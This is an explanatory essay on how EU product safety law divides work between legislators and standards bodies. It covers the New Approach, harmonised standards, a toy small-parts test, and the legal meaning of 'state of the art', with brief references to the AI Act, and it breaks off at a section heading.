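# The EU's New Approach: legislated safety objectives, technical standards, and whether the division holds for AI

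## How EU product law divides the work between legislators and standards bodies

The European Union regulates the safety of most industrial products, including toys, machinery and pressure equipment, through the New Approach. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted this method by a resolution in 1985. Legislators set the safety objectives that a product must meet, and private standards bodies write technical standards that cover details such as dimensions and test methods. Manufacturers may follow these standards or meet the objectives in another way. The EU kept an older method for cars, food and cosmetics, in which public authorities adopt the technical specifications themselves, as the standards body CEN notes in *The 'New Approach'*. In 2024, the EU's legislators modeled the AI Act on the New Approach.

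### From a law to a product on sale

The European Parliament and the Council adopt a law for a whole family of products, on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The core of the law is a list of essential requirements, which are binding objectives a product must meet before a manufacturer may put it on the EU market. An essential requirement normally names a result to reach or a danger to deal with, and leaves the design open. According to CEN, drafters leave out specific technical solutions so that the text stays valid as technology changes. Whoever assesses a product then judges it by the technical knowledge of the day, usually called the "state of the art" in legal texts. The wording still has to be definite enough for an assessor to tell whether a product passes.

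The Commission next sends a standardisation request, a formal order for standards, to one or more of the three European standardisation organisations. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, ETSI covers telecommunications, and CEN covers most other fields. A European standard that one of them writes in response is called a harmonised standard. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, then adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

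A harmonised standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The citation gives the standard's number and title but not its text. Once the standard is cited, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, so national authorities must treat the product as meeting the essential requirements, as far as the standard covers them, unless someone shows otherwise.

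The standard remains voluntary. A manufacturer may use a different technical specification but must then demonstrate that it satisfies the essential requirements, as the European Commission explains in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016* (2016). This usually means bringing in an outside assessor.

Conformity assessment, the demonstration that a product complies, takes place before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer does the assessment alone for some products and with a notified body for others. A notified body is an independent testing or certification organisation, possibly a private company, that a member state has authorised for the task and reported ("notified") to the Commission and the other member states. Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it complies. Public officials usually have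 not examined the product by this point. Each member state's market surveillance authorities then check goods on the market and can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall them.

Three general laws connect these parts across sectors. Regulation 1025/2012 provides the legal basis for using European standards and sets participation rules for the three organisations (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The New Legislative Framework of 2008 contains common provisions on conformity assessment, and Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists all three as under review. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the standardisation regulation, and Parliament and the Council must still examine the proposal (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid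 innovation pressures*, 2026).

### A toy duck and a test cylinder

The manufacturer of a wooden duck on wheels for two-year-olds must currently comply with Directive 2009/48/EC, the toy safety directive. Its successor is *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, which Parliament and the Council adopted in November 2025. The regulation applies in full from 1 August 2030, though its chapter on notified bodies has applied since January 2026. The two laws' rules on choking hardly differ, judging by how Compliance Gate, a publisher of guides to product rules, restates the directive's rule.

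Under the 2025 regulation's general safety requirement, a toy must not endanger the safety or health of users or other people when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". An annex adds particular requirements for each kind of hazard, from flammability to hygiene. The relevant one for the duck is that toys clearly intended for children under 36 months, along with their components and any detachable parts, must be "of such dimensions as to prevent them being swallowed or inhaled". The same rule covers toys that children could mistake for food and toys meant to go in the mouth.

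That rule gives no figure in millimetres, so an engineer at the duck factory cannot tell from it whether a wheel 25 mm across is lawful.

The figure comes from EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys. A "small part" is one that fits inside a test cylinder. Compliance Gate's *Small Parts Regulations and Warnings in the European Union*, citing the Finnish safety agency Tukes, gives the cylinder's height as 57.1 mm and its diameter as 31.77 mm. The Government of Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011) describe a nearly identical cylinder in more detail. Its inner diameter is 31.7 mm and its base slopes at 45 degrees, so its depth runs from 25.4 mm on one side to 57.1 mm on the other.

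According to the Belgian research centre Centexbel, the tester puts the part into the cylinder in any orientation, without squeezing it. If it fits, it is a small part, and a toy for under-threes may not have it. The test covers the whole toy, its removable parts and any pieces that break off. If the duck's 25 mm wheel comes off, the duck fails. If the wheel were 45 mm across, the duck would pass on this point because the wheel could not enter the cylinder.

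Even if the firm fits the larger wheels and follows EN 71-1 and the other cited standards for its paint and materials, it must still carry out a safety assessment, analysing the hazards the duck may present and how far children might be exposed to them. If the standards it followed cover every relevant requirement the assessment identifies, the firm uses a procedure called internal production control, in which it checks its own design and production without an outside body. It compiles a technical file, creates a digital product passport (an online record that replaces the older declaration of conformity), affixes the CE marking and keeps the records for ten years. Because of the presumption of conformity, the firm does not have to justify a cylinder 31.7 mm wide instead of one 35 mm wide.

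Suppose the firm believes that a small wheel's shape makes it impossible to swallow, and wants to keep the wheel even though it fits the cylinder. The firm can try, because no toy maker has to use a harmonised standard (Centexbel is wrong to call EN 71-1 "mandatory"). But the burden of proof then shifts to the firm, which must show that the wheel's dimensions prevent a child under three from swallowing or inhaling it. That would presumably require anatomical data or accident records.

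The firm must also submit the duck to a notified body for EU-type examination. The notified body may issue a certificate only if it finds that the toy meets the essential requirements, and it must review the certificate at least every five years. The firm must keep its production in line with the approved type. Examination is also compulsory where no cited standard covers the hazard, where the firm has applied a standard only in part, where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction that affects the toy, or where the firm concludes that the toy's nature or design calls for an outside check.

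Because notified bodies are paid by the firms they assess, the legislators wrote rules to protect their judgement. A notified body needs accreditation. It may not design, make or sell the toys it examines, or advise their makers. The pay of its senior managers and assessors may not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. The Commission and the other member states have two months to object before a new body starts work.

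If standards bodies do not produce an adequate standard, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements and carry the same presumption of conformity. For toys, it may do so only in exceptional cases. It must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or produced an inadequate standard. There must also be no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Once the Commission cites one, it must repeal or amend the specifications that cover the same requirements.

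The presumption of conformity does not stop authorities from acting against a dangerous toy once it is on sale. Under the 2009 directive, some toys that met every particular requirement when they went on the market still turned out to put children at risk. The 2025 regulation records this in its preamble and gives market surveillance authorities power to act against any toy that presents a risk, even if it meets every particular requirement. If the manufacturer does not correct the problem in time, the authority must restrict or ban the toy on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, and must indicate whether the toy failed the essential requirements or the standard itself had shortcomings. A reported shortcoming can lead to a change in the standard.

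### Three decisions in one rule

The small-parts rule contains three decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is what harm to prevent, in this case small children choking on toys. The second is the technical means of preventing it, a rigid cylinder of fixed size and a procedure for using it. The third is how much risk may remain once a toy has passed the test.

Parliament and the Council chose which harm to prevent, and the standards body chose the technical means. It is less clear who decided how much risk to accept. The EU regulation defines risk as a combination of how probable a hazard is and how severe the resulting harm would be, and by that definition no cylinder eliminates the risk of choking. The American toy regulator, the CPSC, also uses a small parts cylinder, which approximates the fully expanded throat of a child under three, according to its *Small Parts and Choking Hazard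 Labeling FAQs*. But children's throats vary, and a part one millimetre too wide for the cylinder passes the test. A wider cylinder would catch more dangerous parts but also rule out more harmless ones. Whoever set the width at 31.7 mm therefore decided how much of each kind of error to accept, even if it seemed like a question of measurement at the time.

The legislators made part of the decision about small parts in toys by setting the age limit at 36 months. A toy for four-year-olds may contain small parts if it carries a warning. For some other hazards the legislators went further and set the permitted level in the law, while for others they left it open.

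| Hazard | Requirement in the 2025 toy regulation | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Power supply of no more than 24 volts direct current, or the equivalent alternating current | Parliament and Council |
| Lead, mercury, arsenic and three other toxic substances | Limits at half the values that the relevant scientific body considers safe | Parliament and Council, with power for the Commission to revise |
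| Noise | No exposure above the level at which employers must start to protect workers | Parliament and Council set the ceiling; the values must also suit the type of toy |
| Sharp edges and cords | Risk of injury "reduced as much as possible" | No figure in the law |
| Small parts | Dimensions that prevent swallowing or inhaling | No figure in the law; EN 71-1 supplies the cylinder |

In the entry on sharp edges, "as much as possible" sets no clear limit, because a manufacturer can nearly always round an edge a little more by spending more money or making the toy work less well. If a standard contains a radius or a test for edges, the standards body has set the limit. Otherwise the manufacturer decides, and a notified body or a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

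The arrangement is still reasonable for toys. Engineers are better placed than members of parliament to design a test cylinder, and if they choose a dimension badly, accidents reveal the harm. Authorities can then recall the toy, and the Commission can have the standard changed. But the European Commission writes in its Blue Guide that the method is appropriate only where legislators can distinguish essential requirements from technical specifications, and where the hazards are suitable for standardisation. A decision about acceptable risk does not clearly meet the first condition, because it is partly a judgement about what society should tolerate and partly a number in a test.

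Legislators therefore decide which harms to prevent, and standards bodies specify the technical means. This leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable, and whether the division of labour can work for catastrophes caused by general-purpose AI models, where nobody can count on learning the acceptable level from accidents.

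## From detailed directives to the 1985 resolution

The Council turned to the New Approach because its earlier way of removing trade barriers had stalled. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, banned restrictions on imports between member states but let each state keep out goods to protect health and safety, so manufacturers still faced different technical rules in each country. One lift maker estimated that these differences accounted for 8 to 10% of its production costs, according to the European Commission's *A New Community Standards Policy* (1990).

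The Community's remedy was to replace national rules with common ones. The Council did this through directives, laws that each member state must write into its own law. Under Article 100 of the treaty, every government had to agree to each directive.

### Technical detail by unanimous vote

In May 1969 the Council set a timetable for adopting 114 directives on industrial products by the end of 1970. It had adopted only 10 by then and did not reach its hundredth until June 1978 (Falke and Joerges, 1991, *"Traditional" Harmonisation Policy, European Consumer Protection Programmes and the New Approach*). Most of the directives differed little from technical standards. Those on motor vehicles ran to 602 pages by 1985, not counting amendments, and one Commission proposal spent 80 pages on a single component of one type of narrow vehicle. Article 100 did not distinguish between aims and details,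 so a government could block a directive over a test method even if it agreed on the level of safety.

The Commission proposed a directive on car headrests in December 1974. The Council planned to adopt it by January 1976 but did so only in October 1978. The Commission had proposed a directive on safety windscreens in September 1971, and the Council still had not adopted it when Falke and Joerges were writing in the late 1980s. The Community wanted car makers to need approval in only one country, which all the others would accept. By October 1978 the rules for nearly every component were ready, but the scheme could not start because rules on windscreens, tyres, and weights and dimensions were still missing.

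Technical detail was one problem with cars, but governments also disagreed about whether manufacturers from outside the Community should benefit from the single approval. A shorter directive would not have settled that disagreement.

The European Commission acknowledged that the technology had sometimes changed by the time governments agreed on a text. Later changes required further legislation, and by the end of 1986 the Commission had adopted 74 directives just to keep earlier ones up to date. In 1984, one of the programme's best years, the Council and the Commission together adopted 23 directives, while Germany's DIN published 1,418 standards and its British counterpart 609. These figures are not directly comparable, because a directive usually covers more ground than a standard, but Falke and Joerges still conclude that the Community could not keep pace with national rule-making.

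In 1978 the Commission proposed that the Council pass a framework law for construction products and let the Commission set the implementing rules, working with a committee of national officials. Governments hesitated to transfer so much power, the European Parliament distrusted the committee, and the industry disliked the prospect of detailed rules from a central bureaucracy. The Commission eventually abandoned the plan. In March 1985 a British minister, Paul Channon, told the House of Commons in a written answer that technical harmonisation had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

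### Safety objectives for electrical goods

The Community already had one law that worked differently. The Low Voltage Directive of 19 February 1973 applied to most electrical equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current, from household appliances to cables. It required that equipment not endanger people, domestic animals or property when properly installed, maintained and used. An annex added eleven safety objectives in very general terms, for example that insulation had to suit foreseeable conditions.

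CENELEC, the electrical standards body, wrote the detailed standards. Authorities had to presume that equipment meeting a CENELEC standard also met the safety objectives. If CENELEC had not yet written a standard, an international standard could take its place, or a national one if there was no international standard. A manufacturer could also depart from the standards and rely on an expert report. According to industry figures from the early 1980s, harmonised standards covered more than 90% of turnover in the equipment concerned.

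For years, many officials in the Commission and national governments nevertheless regarded the directive as a mistake that nobody should repeat. The German legal writer E. Röhling had set out the main objection in 1972. If the law contains only vague objectives that nobody disputes, he argued, standards bodies decide how much danger the public must face. Those bodies consisted largely of business representatives and were under no effective public control. National parliaments also lost what little influence they had through their ministers in the Council.

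In practice, governments kept some control. German officials examined each new CENELEC text for safety problems before the national standards body could publish it, and a serious objection stopped the text from becoming a harmonised standard. They used the directive's safeguard clause for this, although it was meant to let states remove unsafe equipment from the market. Countries had agreed on the safety objectives but evidently still disagreed about how safe equipment should be. Experts estimated that, in 1983, about a third of the harmonised standards contained national deviations because countries' legal safety requirements differed.

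Falke and Joerges doubted that the model would transfer easily to other industries. Electrical engineers had decades of experience with safety standards, and the industry needed common rules anyway because appliances from many makers connect to the same networks. In 1986 CENELEC had 501 standards for this one field, while CEN had 159 for all the others.

### Cassis de Dijon

The other precursor was a European Court of Justice judgment of 20 February 1979. Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The Court ruled against Germany, holding that member states may regulate products where no Community rule exists, but that a national rule that keeps out goods from another member state must be necessary for a purpose such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax control.

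In 1980 the Commission drew the general principle of mutual recognition from the case. A product lawfully made and sold in one member state should in principle be free to enter the others, even if their technical rules differ. Legislators would then need common rules only where national barriers were still lawful, and for industrial products those barriers were mainly safety rules.

Falke and Joerges argue that the Commission overstated the ruling, because the Court left states wide discretion over safety. Their clearest example is a 1986 judgment on woodworking machines. French law required machines that protected users from their own mistakes, while the German approach relied on training workers to handle problems. The Commission argued that France must admit foreign machines that were just as safe. The Court accepted the principle but ruled for France, because the Commission had not shown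 that the German approach protected users equally well. Accident statistics would not have been enough to show this, since they do not account for differences in how well workers are trained.

Mutual recognition therefore could not settle whether a machine should be safe for a careless worker or only for a trained one. The Court could strike down a national rule but could not replace it with a common one, which left legislators with a limited but difficult task.

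### The 1985 resolution

On 31 January 1985 the Commission proposed to concentrate legislation on such safety needs and to extend the method of the Low Voltage Directive to other industries. The Council of the European Communities approved the plan in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). An annex contains an outline for future directives and the four principles behind the division of labour that the EU still uses. Legislators harmonise only the essential requirements, and products that meet them may move freely throughout the Community. Standards bodies draw up the technical specifications, taking account of the current stage of technology. The specifications remain voluntary, but national authorities must presume that products made to harmonised standards meet the essential requirements.

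The Council added two conditions for the system to work. The standards must "offer a guarantee of quality" with regard to the essential requirements, and public authorities must "keep intact their responsibility for the protection of safety" on their territory.

To meet the condition on quality, the Council relied mainly on mandates, as standardisation requests were then called. When carrying out mandates, the standards bodies had to follow guidelines they had agreed with the Commission in November 1984. These covered staff, technical resources and the participation of public authorities, manufacturers, users, consumers and unions. But a mandate gave the Commission limited control. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency, in *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards*, likens mandates to service contracts between independent institutions, and a standards body may turn one down. The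 resolution also did not require officials to check the whole content of a European standard before it was cited, and stricter Commission review came much later.

The move to standards bodies also changed how countries voted on technical detail. Under Article 100, any government could veto a test method. CEN and CENELEC could approve a standard by a weighted majority of their national members, and after the 1984 agreement, members of both bodies had to adopt it even if they had been outvoted.

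The safeguard clause helped meet the condition on public responsibility. If a member state finds that a product might compromise safety, it must withdraw, ban or restrict it, even if the product has a valid certificate or declaration. The state then informs the Commission and explains whether the product followed no standard and failed the essential requirements, the manufacturer applied a standard incorrectly, or there was "a shortcoming in the standards themselves".

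When a state blames the standard for a dangerous product, a standing committee of national representatives gives an opinion, and the Commission decides whether to remove the standard from the official list. If necessary, the Commission gives the standards body a new or revised mandate. A state can also object to a standard, or to a draft, before any dangerous product appears. Under the clause, a product can therefore meet the standard in full and still break the law.

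### The precision test

The Council also specified that the essential requirements had to be "worded precisely enough" to create legally binding obligations that authorities could enforce. When no standards existed, certification bodies had to be able to certify "straight away" that products met the requirements. Only a new Council directive could amend the requirements.

This test supports the claim that legislators keep the political decision. If a certifier can decide from the law alone whether a product passes, the legislators have decided what counts as safe enough, and a later standard merely offers one way to comply. Otherwise, the certifier has to wait for the standard, and the people who write it have made that decision.

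The other safeguards in the resolution depend on the same test. Standards are voluntary only if a firm can ignore them and still show that its product complies with the law. An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity only if it can compare the product with the law directly, and it can find a shortcoming in a standard only if it has some other measure of safety. Without precise requirements, public authorities would remain responsible for safety but have no independent way to judge it.

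A requirement can pass the test and still leave part of the decision to others. For example, a certifier could apply the choking rule for toys without the test cylinder, but would have to decide what size of part is too large for a small child to swallow. The Council wrote only that a requirement's degree of detail "will depend on the subject matter".

The Council accepted that the approach "would have little sense" where legislators had to include many manufacturing specifications to protect the public. It therefore prioritized safety over health protection when choosing where to apply the new method. It also left existing work on motor vehicles alone and suggested starting with engineering products and building materials instead.

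The sentence about certifying products without standards was not in the Commission's January proposal, and it soon met resistance. The economist Jacques Pelkmans warned that it could endanger the whole plan, presumably because legislators would have to put the technical detail back into directives. The European Parliament's economic committee wanted to delete it. Lord Cockfield, the commissioner for the internal market, replied to a member of the Parliament that the sentence only commented on how the requirements related to the means of proving conformity. He did not expect it to lead to very detailed directives, because experienced testing bodies would interpret clear requirements correctly.

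Falke and Joerges thought that Cockfield's answer evaded the issue. His answer also weakens the claim about political control. If a requirement works only because an experienced tester knows how to interpret it, the tester makes part of the decision.

The first laws and proposals under the New Approach varied widely in precision. The 1987 directive on simple pressure vessels specified materials in detail and set minimum thicknesses. The Commission explained that Community institutions should settle differences of principle about safety, which would otherwise "inevitably reappear" in the standards bodies. The Parliament's economic committee complained that the proposal retained elements of the old method. That same year, the Commission proposed a construction products directive with requirements for finished buildings, such as stability and fire safety. It conceded that an approved body could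 not generally certify a product directly against these requirements. For products without adequate standards, it proposed a separate system of technical approvals.

Later experience suggests that vague requirements can be workable. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency compared the Low Voltage Directive, whose requirements fill one page, with the machinery directive, where they are about 20 times as long. The shorter text was no harder to implement. But this shows only that the system functioned, and in the electrical field it relied on an unusually complete set of standards. The agency also noted that proving compliance without a standard could be so burdensome that distributors often rejected products that did not follow one. A voluntary standard can therefore become compulsory in practice, however precise the law is.

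A 1994 directive restricting nickel in certain products, which officially was not part of the New Approach, shows how a requirement that depends on technical standards can be delayed. The legislators postponed its entry into force until CEN's test methods appeared in the Official Journal, which took more than five years.

### What supporters expected and critics doubted

Supporters expected the New Approach, above all, to speed up harmonisation. The Council of the European Communities wanted a single directive to settle the regulatory problems of a very large number of products "at a stroke", without frequent amendments. It also hoped that common standards would make European industry more competitive. The British government hoped for faster harmonisation too.

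The early results were encouraging. The Commission proposed the pressure vessels directive in March 1986, and the Council adopted it 15 months later. A package of 15 directives that the Council adopted under the old method in September 1984 had waited nine years on average. Part of the later improvement came from the Single European Act, a treaty reform that extended majority voting in the Council from 1 July 1987. But the Council adopted the pressure vessels directive six days earlier, so majority voting cannot explain its speed.

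The standards came more slowly. In 1980 the European Commission hoped for several hundred new European standards a year, but the combined total of CEN and CENELEC standards grew only from 492 that year to 829 in 1986. At the end of 1989 the Commission was still asking the standards bodies to speed up.

The most thorough early criticism came from a study the Commission had ordered. Christian Joerges led the work and examined Community policy with Josef Falke and Hans-W. Micklitz, while Gert Brüggemeier contributed to the surveys of British and German product safety law. They did not want to return to the old method, but they doubted that the new one could protect the public without further legislation.

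Joerges questioned the assumption that national safety rules mostly pursued equivalent aims. In 1969 the Community had considered common rules indispensable because national rules differed too much, and he could not see what had changed outside the electrical sector. He also thought the safeguard clause had to serve too many purposes, since it covered both the slow correction of weak standards and poor certification and the urgent response to newly discovered dangers. If one state banned a dangerous product and the Commission agreed, the resolution still gave the Commission no way to compel the other states to act.

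CEN and CENELEC had promised that consumers and trade unions could take part in standardisation, but it was unclear how. In a companion volume, Joerges and Micklitz called for action on consumer participation and on the internal organisation of standards work. They also recommended a general Community policy on product safety to supplement the New Approach.

The hardest problem was delegation. Röhling had criticised the transfer of lawmaking power to private bodies, and the Court had set limits on delegation as early as 1958. Joerges accepted that the 1985 resolution was more defensible than the Low Voltage Directive, because it demanded more precise requirements and gave public authorities ways to challenge a standard, though he did not think this removed the problem. Greater precision would answer the objection, but it would also bring back the long negotiations over detail that the New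 Approach was meant to end.

Another legal scholar, R. M. Lauwaars, proposed a public European standards institute that could adopt standards by formal decision. Joerges thought governments were unlikely to create one. He suggested strengthening the standing committee of national representatives instead, so that it could send a Commission decision it opposed back to the Council.

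## How "state of the art" came to connect the law and the standards

Under the 1985 resolution, legislators write essential requirements that may bind manufacturers for decades, while the best way of meeting them can change within a few years. Legislators who specify today's best guard or sensor have to amend the law whenever engineers build a better one, as happened repeatedly under the old method. But if the law requires only that a machine be safe, manufacturers cannot tell how much effort they must make.

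Their solution was to pair a fixed objective with a changing benchmark, usually called the "state of the art". The wording of the requirement stays the same, but what a manufacturer must do to meet it changes as technology improves.

EU product laws generally don't define "state of the art", according to KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*. (KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work.) Lawyers and engineers have had to take its meaning mainly from the vocabulary of the standards bodies and from German law.

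### The standards bodies' definition

ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, publish a general vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, first issued in 1976. CEN and CENELEC adopted its 2004 text as the European standard EN 45020, and national bodies then published their own editions, such as SIST's *Standardization and related activities* (2007) in Slovenia. The vocabulary defines the state of the art as the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" for products, processes and services, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience".

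The words "developed" and "consolidated" exclude an idea that has worked only in a laboratory. "At a given time" means the state of the art in 2026 may differ from that in 2020, even for the same kind of product.

Regulators and standards writers in the medical field use the same definition with an added note. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of member state representatives, reproduces it in several versions in its *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024). According to the note, the state of the art is what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology and medicine, and it need not be the most advanced solution. The note makes the requirement less demanding, because a technique can be well developed long before most of a profession accepts it.

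### The Kalkar decision and the three German grades

German lawyers separate these possibilities more carefully by distinguishing three grades of technical requirement. KAN traces this now widely accepted model to *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a German Federal Constitutional Court ruling about a nuclear reactor.

Under the German Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a nuclear plant only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 they issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A local court rejected the claim, but the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology that involved producing and recycling plutonium, and referred the question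 to the Constitutional Court. Like Röhling's objection to the Low Voltage Directive six years earlier, the dispute concerned how far legislators may state an aim and leave others to work out the details.

The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that parliament must itself make the crucial decisions where basic rights are at stake. Whether to permit nuclear energy was such a decision, and parliament had made it. On technical safety, parliament could use open terms. The judges admitted that agencies and courts then have to make up a "regulatory deficit" left by the legislators. But they thought rigid rules would be worse, because a fixed safety standard would hold protection at the level of the year in which parliament passed it. The Court called this "regression at the expense of safety". An open clause instead gave citizens "dynamic protection" of their rights.

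In this argument the Court ranked three formulas that legislators can choose from. The table combines this ranking with KAN's account of how German law has since defined the formulas.

| Grade | What counts | What a manufacturer must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised rules of technology | Solutions that practitioners have tried in the field and that most of them accept | Follow established practice in the trade | Practice lags behind new technology |
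| State of the art | Advanced methods, especially comparable ones that have worked in practice, whether or not most of the trade accepts them | Keep up with the leading firms | Agencies and courts find the facts harder to establish |
| State of science and technology | Precautions that current scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | Take those precautions or do without the licence | Authorities must judge open scientific questions |

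Suppose a research team finds that a sensor could stop a saw blade before it cuts a finger. Under the recognised rules of technology, a saw maker can ignore the sensor until most of the trade has accepted it. Under the state of the art, the maker has to take the sensor seriously once it has been shown to work in practice, even if most competitors still sell saws without one. Under the state of science and technology, the research alone could be enough to require the sensor.

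The Constitutional Court held that, under the strictest grade, authorities must demand whatever precaution the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build that precaution, the authorities must refuse the licence. KAN therefore understates this grade when it describes it as "what is technically feasible at the present time". It is the only one of the three grades that can prevent a product from being built at all. This suits a reactor better than a saw, since few people would want every workshop to close until the sensor was ready.

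### How EU laws word the clause

EU legislators used the phrase "state of the art" in successive laws, with different wording around it, but did not adopt the German ranking.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, refers to the state of the art in both its preamble and its binding text. Under Recital 14 of the preamble, manufacturers should satisfy the essential requirements, but these apply "with discernment", taking account of the state of the art when the machine was built and of technical and economic requirements. Under the third general principle in Annex I, which is binding, the requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art puts some of their objectives out of reach, the manufacturer must design the machine to come as close to those objectives as possible.

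A machine that misses a safety objective can therefore still be sold if nobody could have done better, whereas at Kalkar a finding that the required safety was technically unachievable would have stopped the project.

The directive does not explain how to judge whether a manufacturer could have done better, so the European Commission does so in its guide to the law. A manufacturer must use the most effective technical means available at the time for a reasonable cost. That cost depends on the total cost of the category of machinery concerned and on how serious the harm would be. Cost matters more when the danger is a minor injury from which people recover fully. If a suitable solution already exists for a fatal danger, a manufacturer will find it extremely hard to argue that it costs too much. Manufacturers do not have to use solutions that are still at the research stage or not generally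 available on the market.

The Commission also says that a firm making a series of machines to one design must upgrade the design if better means appear or existing ones become cheaper, with allowance for the time this takes. A design that is lawful to build one year may therefore be unlawful to build the next, even if the legislation has not changed.

The wording for medical devices is different. The first requirement in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 allows only risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". The AI Act borrows the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art". "Generally acknowledged" sounds much more like the German recognised rules of technology than like the German state of the art, and the note about generally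 accepted good practice supports this reading. The state of the art also covers more for medical devices than for machines. Older Commission guidance on clinical evaluation includes the medical alternatives open to the patients concerned, as well as standards and benchmark devices, so the maker of an implant may have to compare it with a treatment that involves no device.

So the same English phrase can mean the most effective affordable means on the market in one sector and what the profession generally accepts in another. The two often coincide, but they differ when one firm is well ahead of the rest, because its rivals can then claim to follow generally accepted practice even though a safer product is already on sale.

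"Taking into account" is also weak wording, and the Medical Device Coordination Group stresses that it differs from "compliance". A notified body must consider the available standards even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. But the product has to comply with the law, and neither a notified body nor a national authority may impose a particular standard on the ground that it represents the state of the art.

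The 2022 edition of the Commission's Blue Guide, which covers all sectors, connects "state of the art" to standards most directly. The Commission writes that the concept of essential requirements rests on an assumption that "the harmonised standards reflect generally acknowledgeable state of the art" and that the standards bodies review them regularly. Under their own rules, those bodies review each standard at least every five years. If a review produces a new edition, the Commission decides when the old one stops giving a presumption of conformity. It usually lets both editions give that presumption for a transitional period.

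Existing certificates generally remain valid after the change, but manufacturers cannot simply rely on them. They must "keep themselves appraised of changes in the state of the art", assess how far the new edition departs from the old one and take any necessary action, which depends on whether the changes affect the essential requirements and the product. The notified body must also follow developments and decide whether an approved type needs further investigation. Where a standard does not cover a requirement, manufacturers must use another specification or work out a solution from general engineering and scientific knowledge.

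These duties are weakest where a standard has fallen behind the state of the art and nobody has revised it. The presumption of conformity continues until the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation. A manufacturer still has to assess the risks of its own product, but an authority that wants more than the standard has to prove that the law requires more.

### A limit, a minimum and a presumption

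Across these clauses the phrase does three different jobs, and writers on product law do not always keep them apart.

The state of the art limits what authorities can demand. A manufacturer accused of selling an unsafe press can answer that no better guard existed at a reasonable price. A blade that cuts wood will also cut a hand, so without such a limit the directive's aim to "eliminate any risk" would rule out most machines.

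The state of the art also sets a minimum, which rises as practice improves. A manufacturer cannot defend an old design on the grounds that it was lawful ten years ago. The Constitutional Court was referring to this effect when it wrote of dynamic protection, and this effect is the reason for preferring an open clause to a list of specifications.

The limit on what a manufacturer must do protects the manufacturer, and the minimum protects the public. If both refer to the same state of the art, they require the same level of safety, which is that of the best current practice. No one can then decide that this practice is not good enough, unless another part of the law allows it.

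Finally, the phrase supports a presumption that a committee's consensus records good practice, so a standard can be used in place of an inquiry into the whole industry. The European Commission reasons that because interested parties develop harmonised standards by consensus, the specifications give a "good indication" of the state of the art at the time of adoption. It also treats the level of safety in a harmonised standard as a benchmark for every manufacturer of that kind of machine. A manufacturer who chooses another solution must make it at least as safe as the standard requires.

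This makes standards only partly voluntary. A saw maker may reject the guard that the standard describes, but must provide at least as much protection as that guard gives. The committee's chosen level of protection thus in effect binds the whole industry. In the 2023 *Orona* case, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that manufacturers may use equivalent alternatives. As the Medical Device Coordination Group reads the judgment, the Court also declined to treat a cited standard as the state of the art in every case, because that depends on the standard's content and clarity.

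German courts have had longer to consider how far to trust a committee's text, and their rulings both support and limit that trust. KAN cites a 1988 judgment in which the Federal Supreme Court found the national DIN standards particularly suitable for determining what prevailing opinion considers necessary for safety. The same court had said in 1987 that standards are not legislation and that people may examine them critically, especially when they are new and unproven. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 1996 that a standard does not count as accepted good practice merely because it exists. In 1998 the Federal Supreme Court held that a DIN standard may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it.

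The German judges measured these standards against the recognised rules of technology, the lowest of the three grades. The Commission presumes that European standards meet a higher one. If a standard can fall short of ordinary good practice, it can certainly fall short of the most effective means on the market.

KAN attributes part of the problem to timing. A committee tries to describe the state of the art on the day it publishes a standard, but a court usually looks at the standard years later, after technology has moved on. Under the standards bodies' guides, a committee should revise a standard once a new technology is stable and established on the market. By then, the leading firms have been using it for some time.

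The other part of the trouble is how committees reach agreement. Consensus is good evidence that nobody at the table strongly objects, but it doesn't show that the solution is the best available. A manufacturer that would have to rebuild its factory has a reason to resist a stricter test, and the others may give way to finish the work. KAN warns committee members against settling for "the lowest common denominator" when a point is contentious, and notes that it is often much easier to find. The warning suggests that consensus alone does not reliably produce the state of the art.

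For medical devices, the edition of a standard that gives a presumption of conformity may not be the one that reflects the state of the art. At a meeting in May 2019, the Commission stated that the most recent edition should count as reflecting the state of the art, whether or not the Official Journal cites it. But only a cited edition gives a presumption of conformity. If the Commission has cited only the old edition, a manufacturer that follows it gets the presumption, while one that follows the new edition must supply further evidence that its device meets the law.

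### What is achievable and what is acceptable

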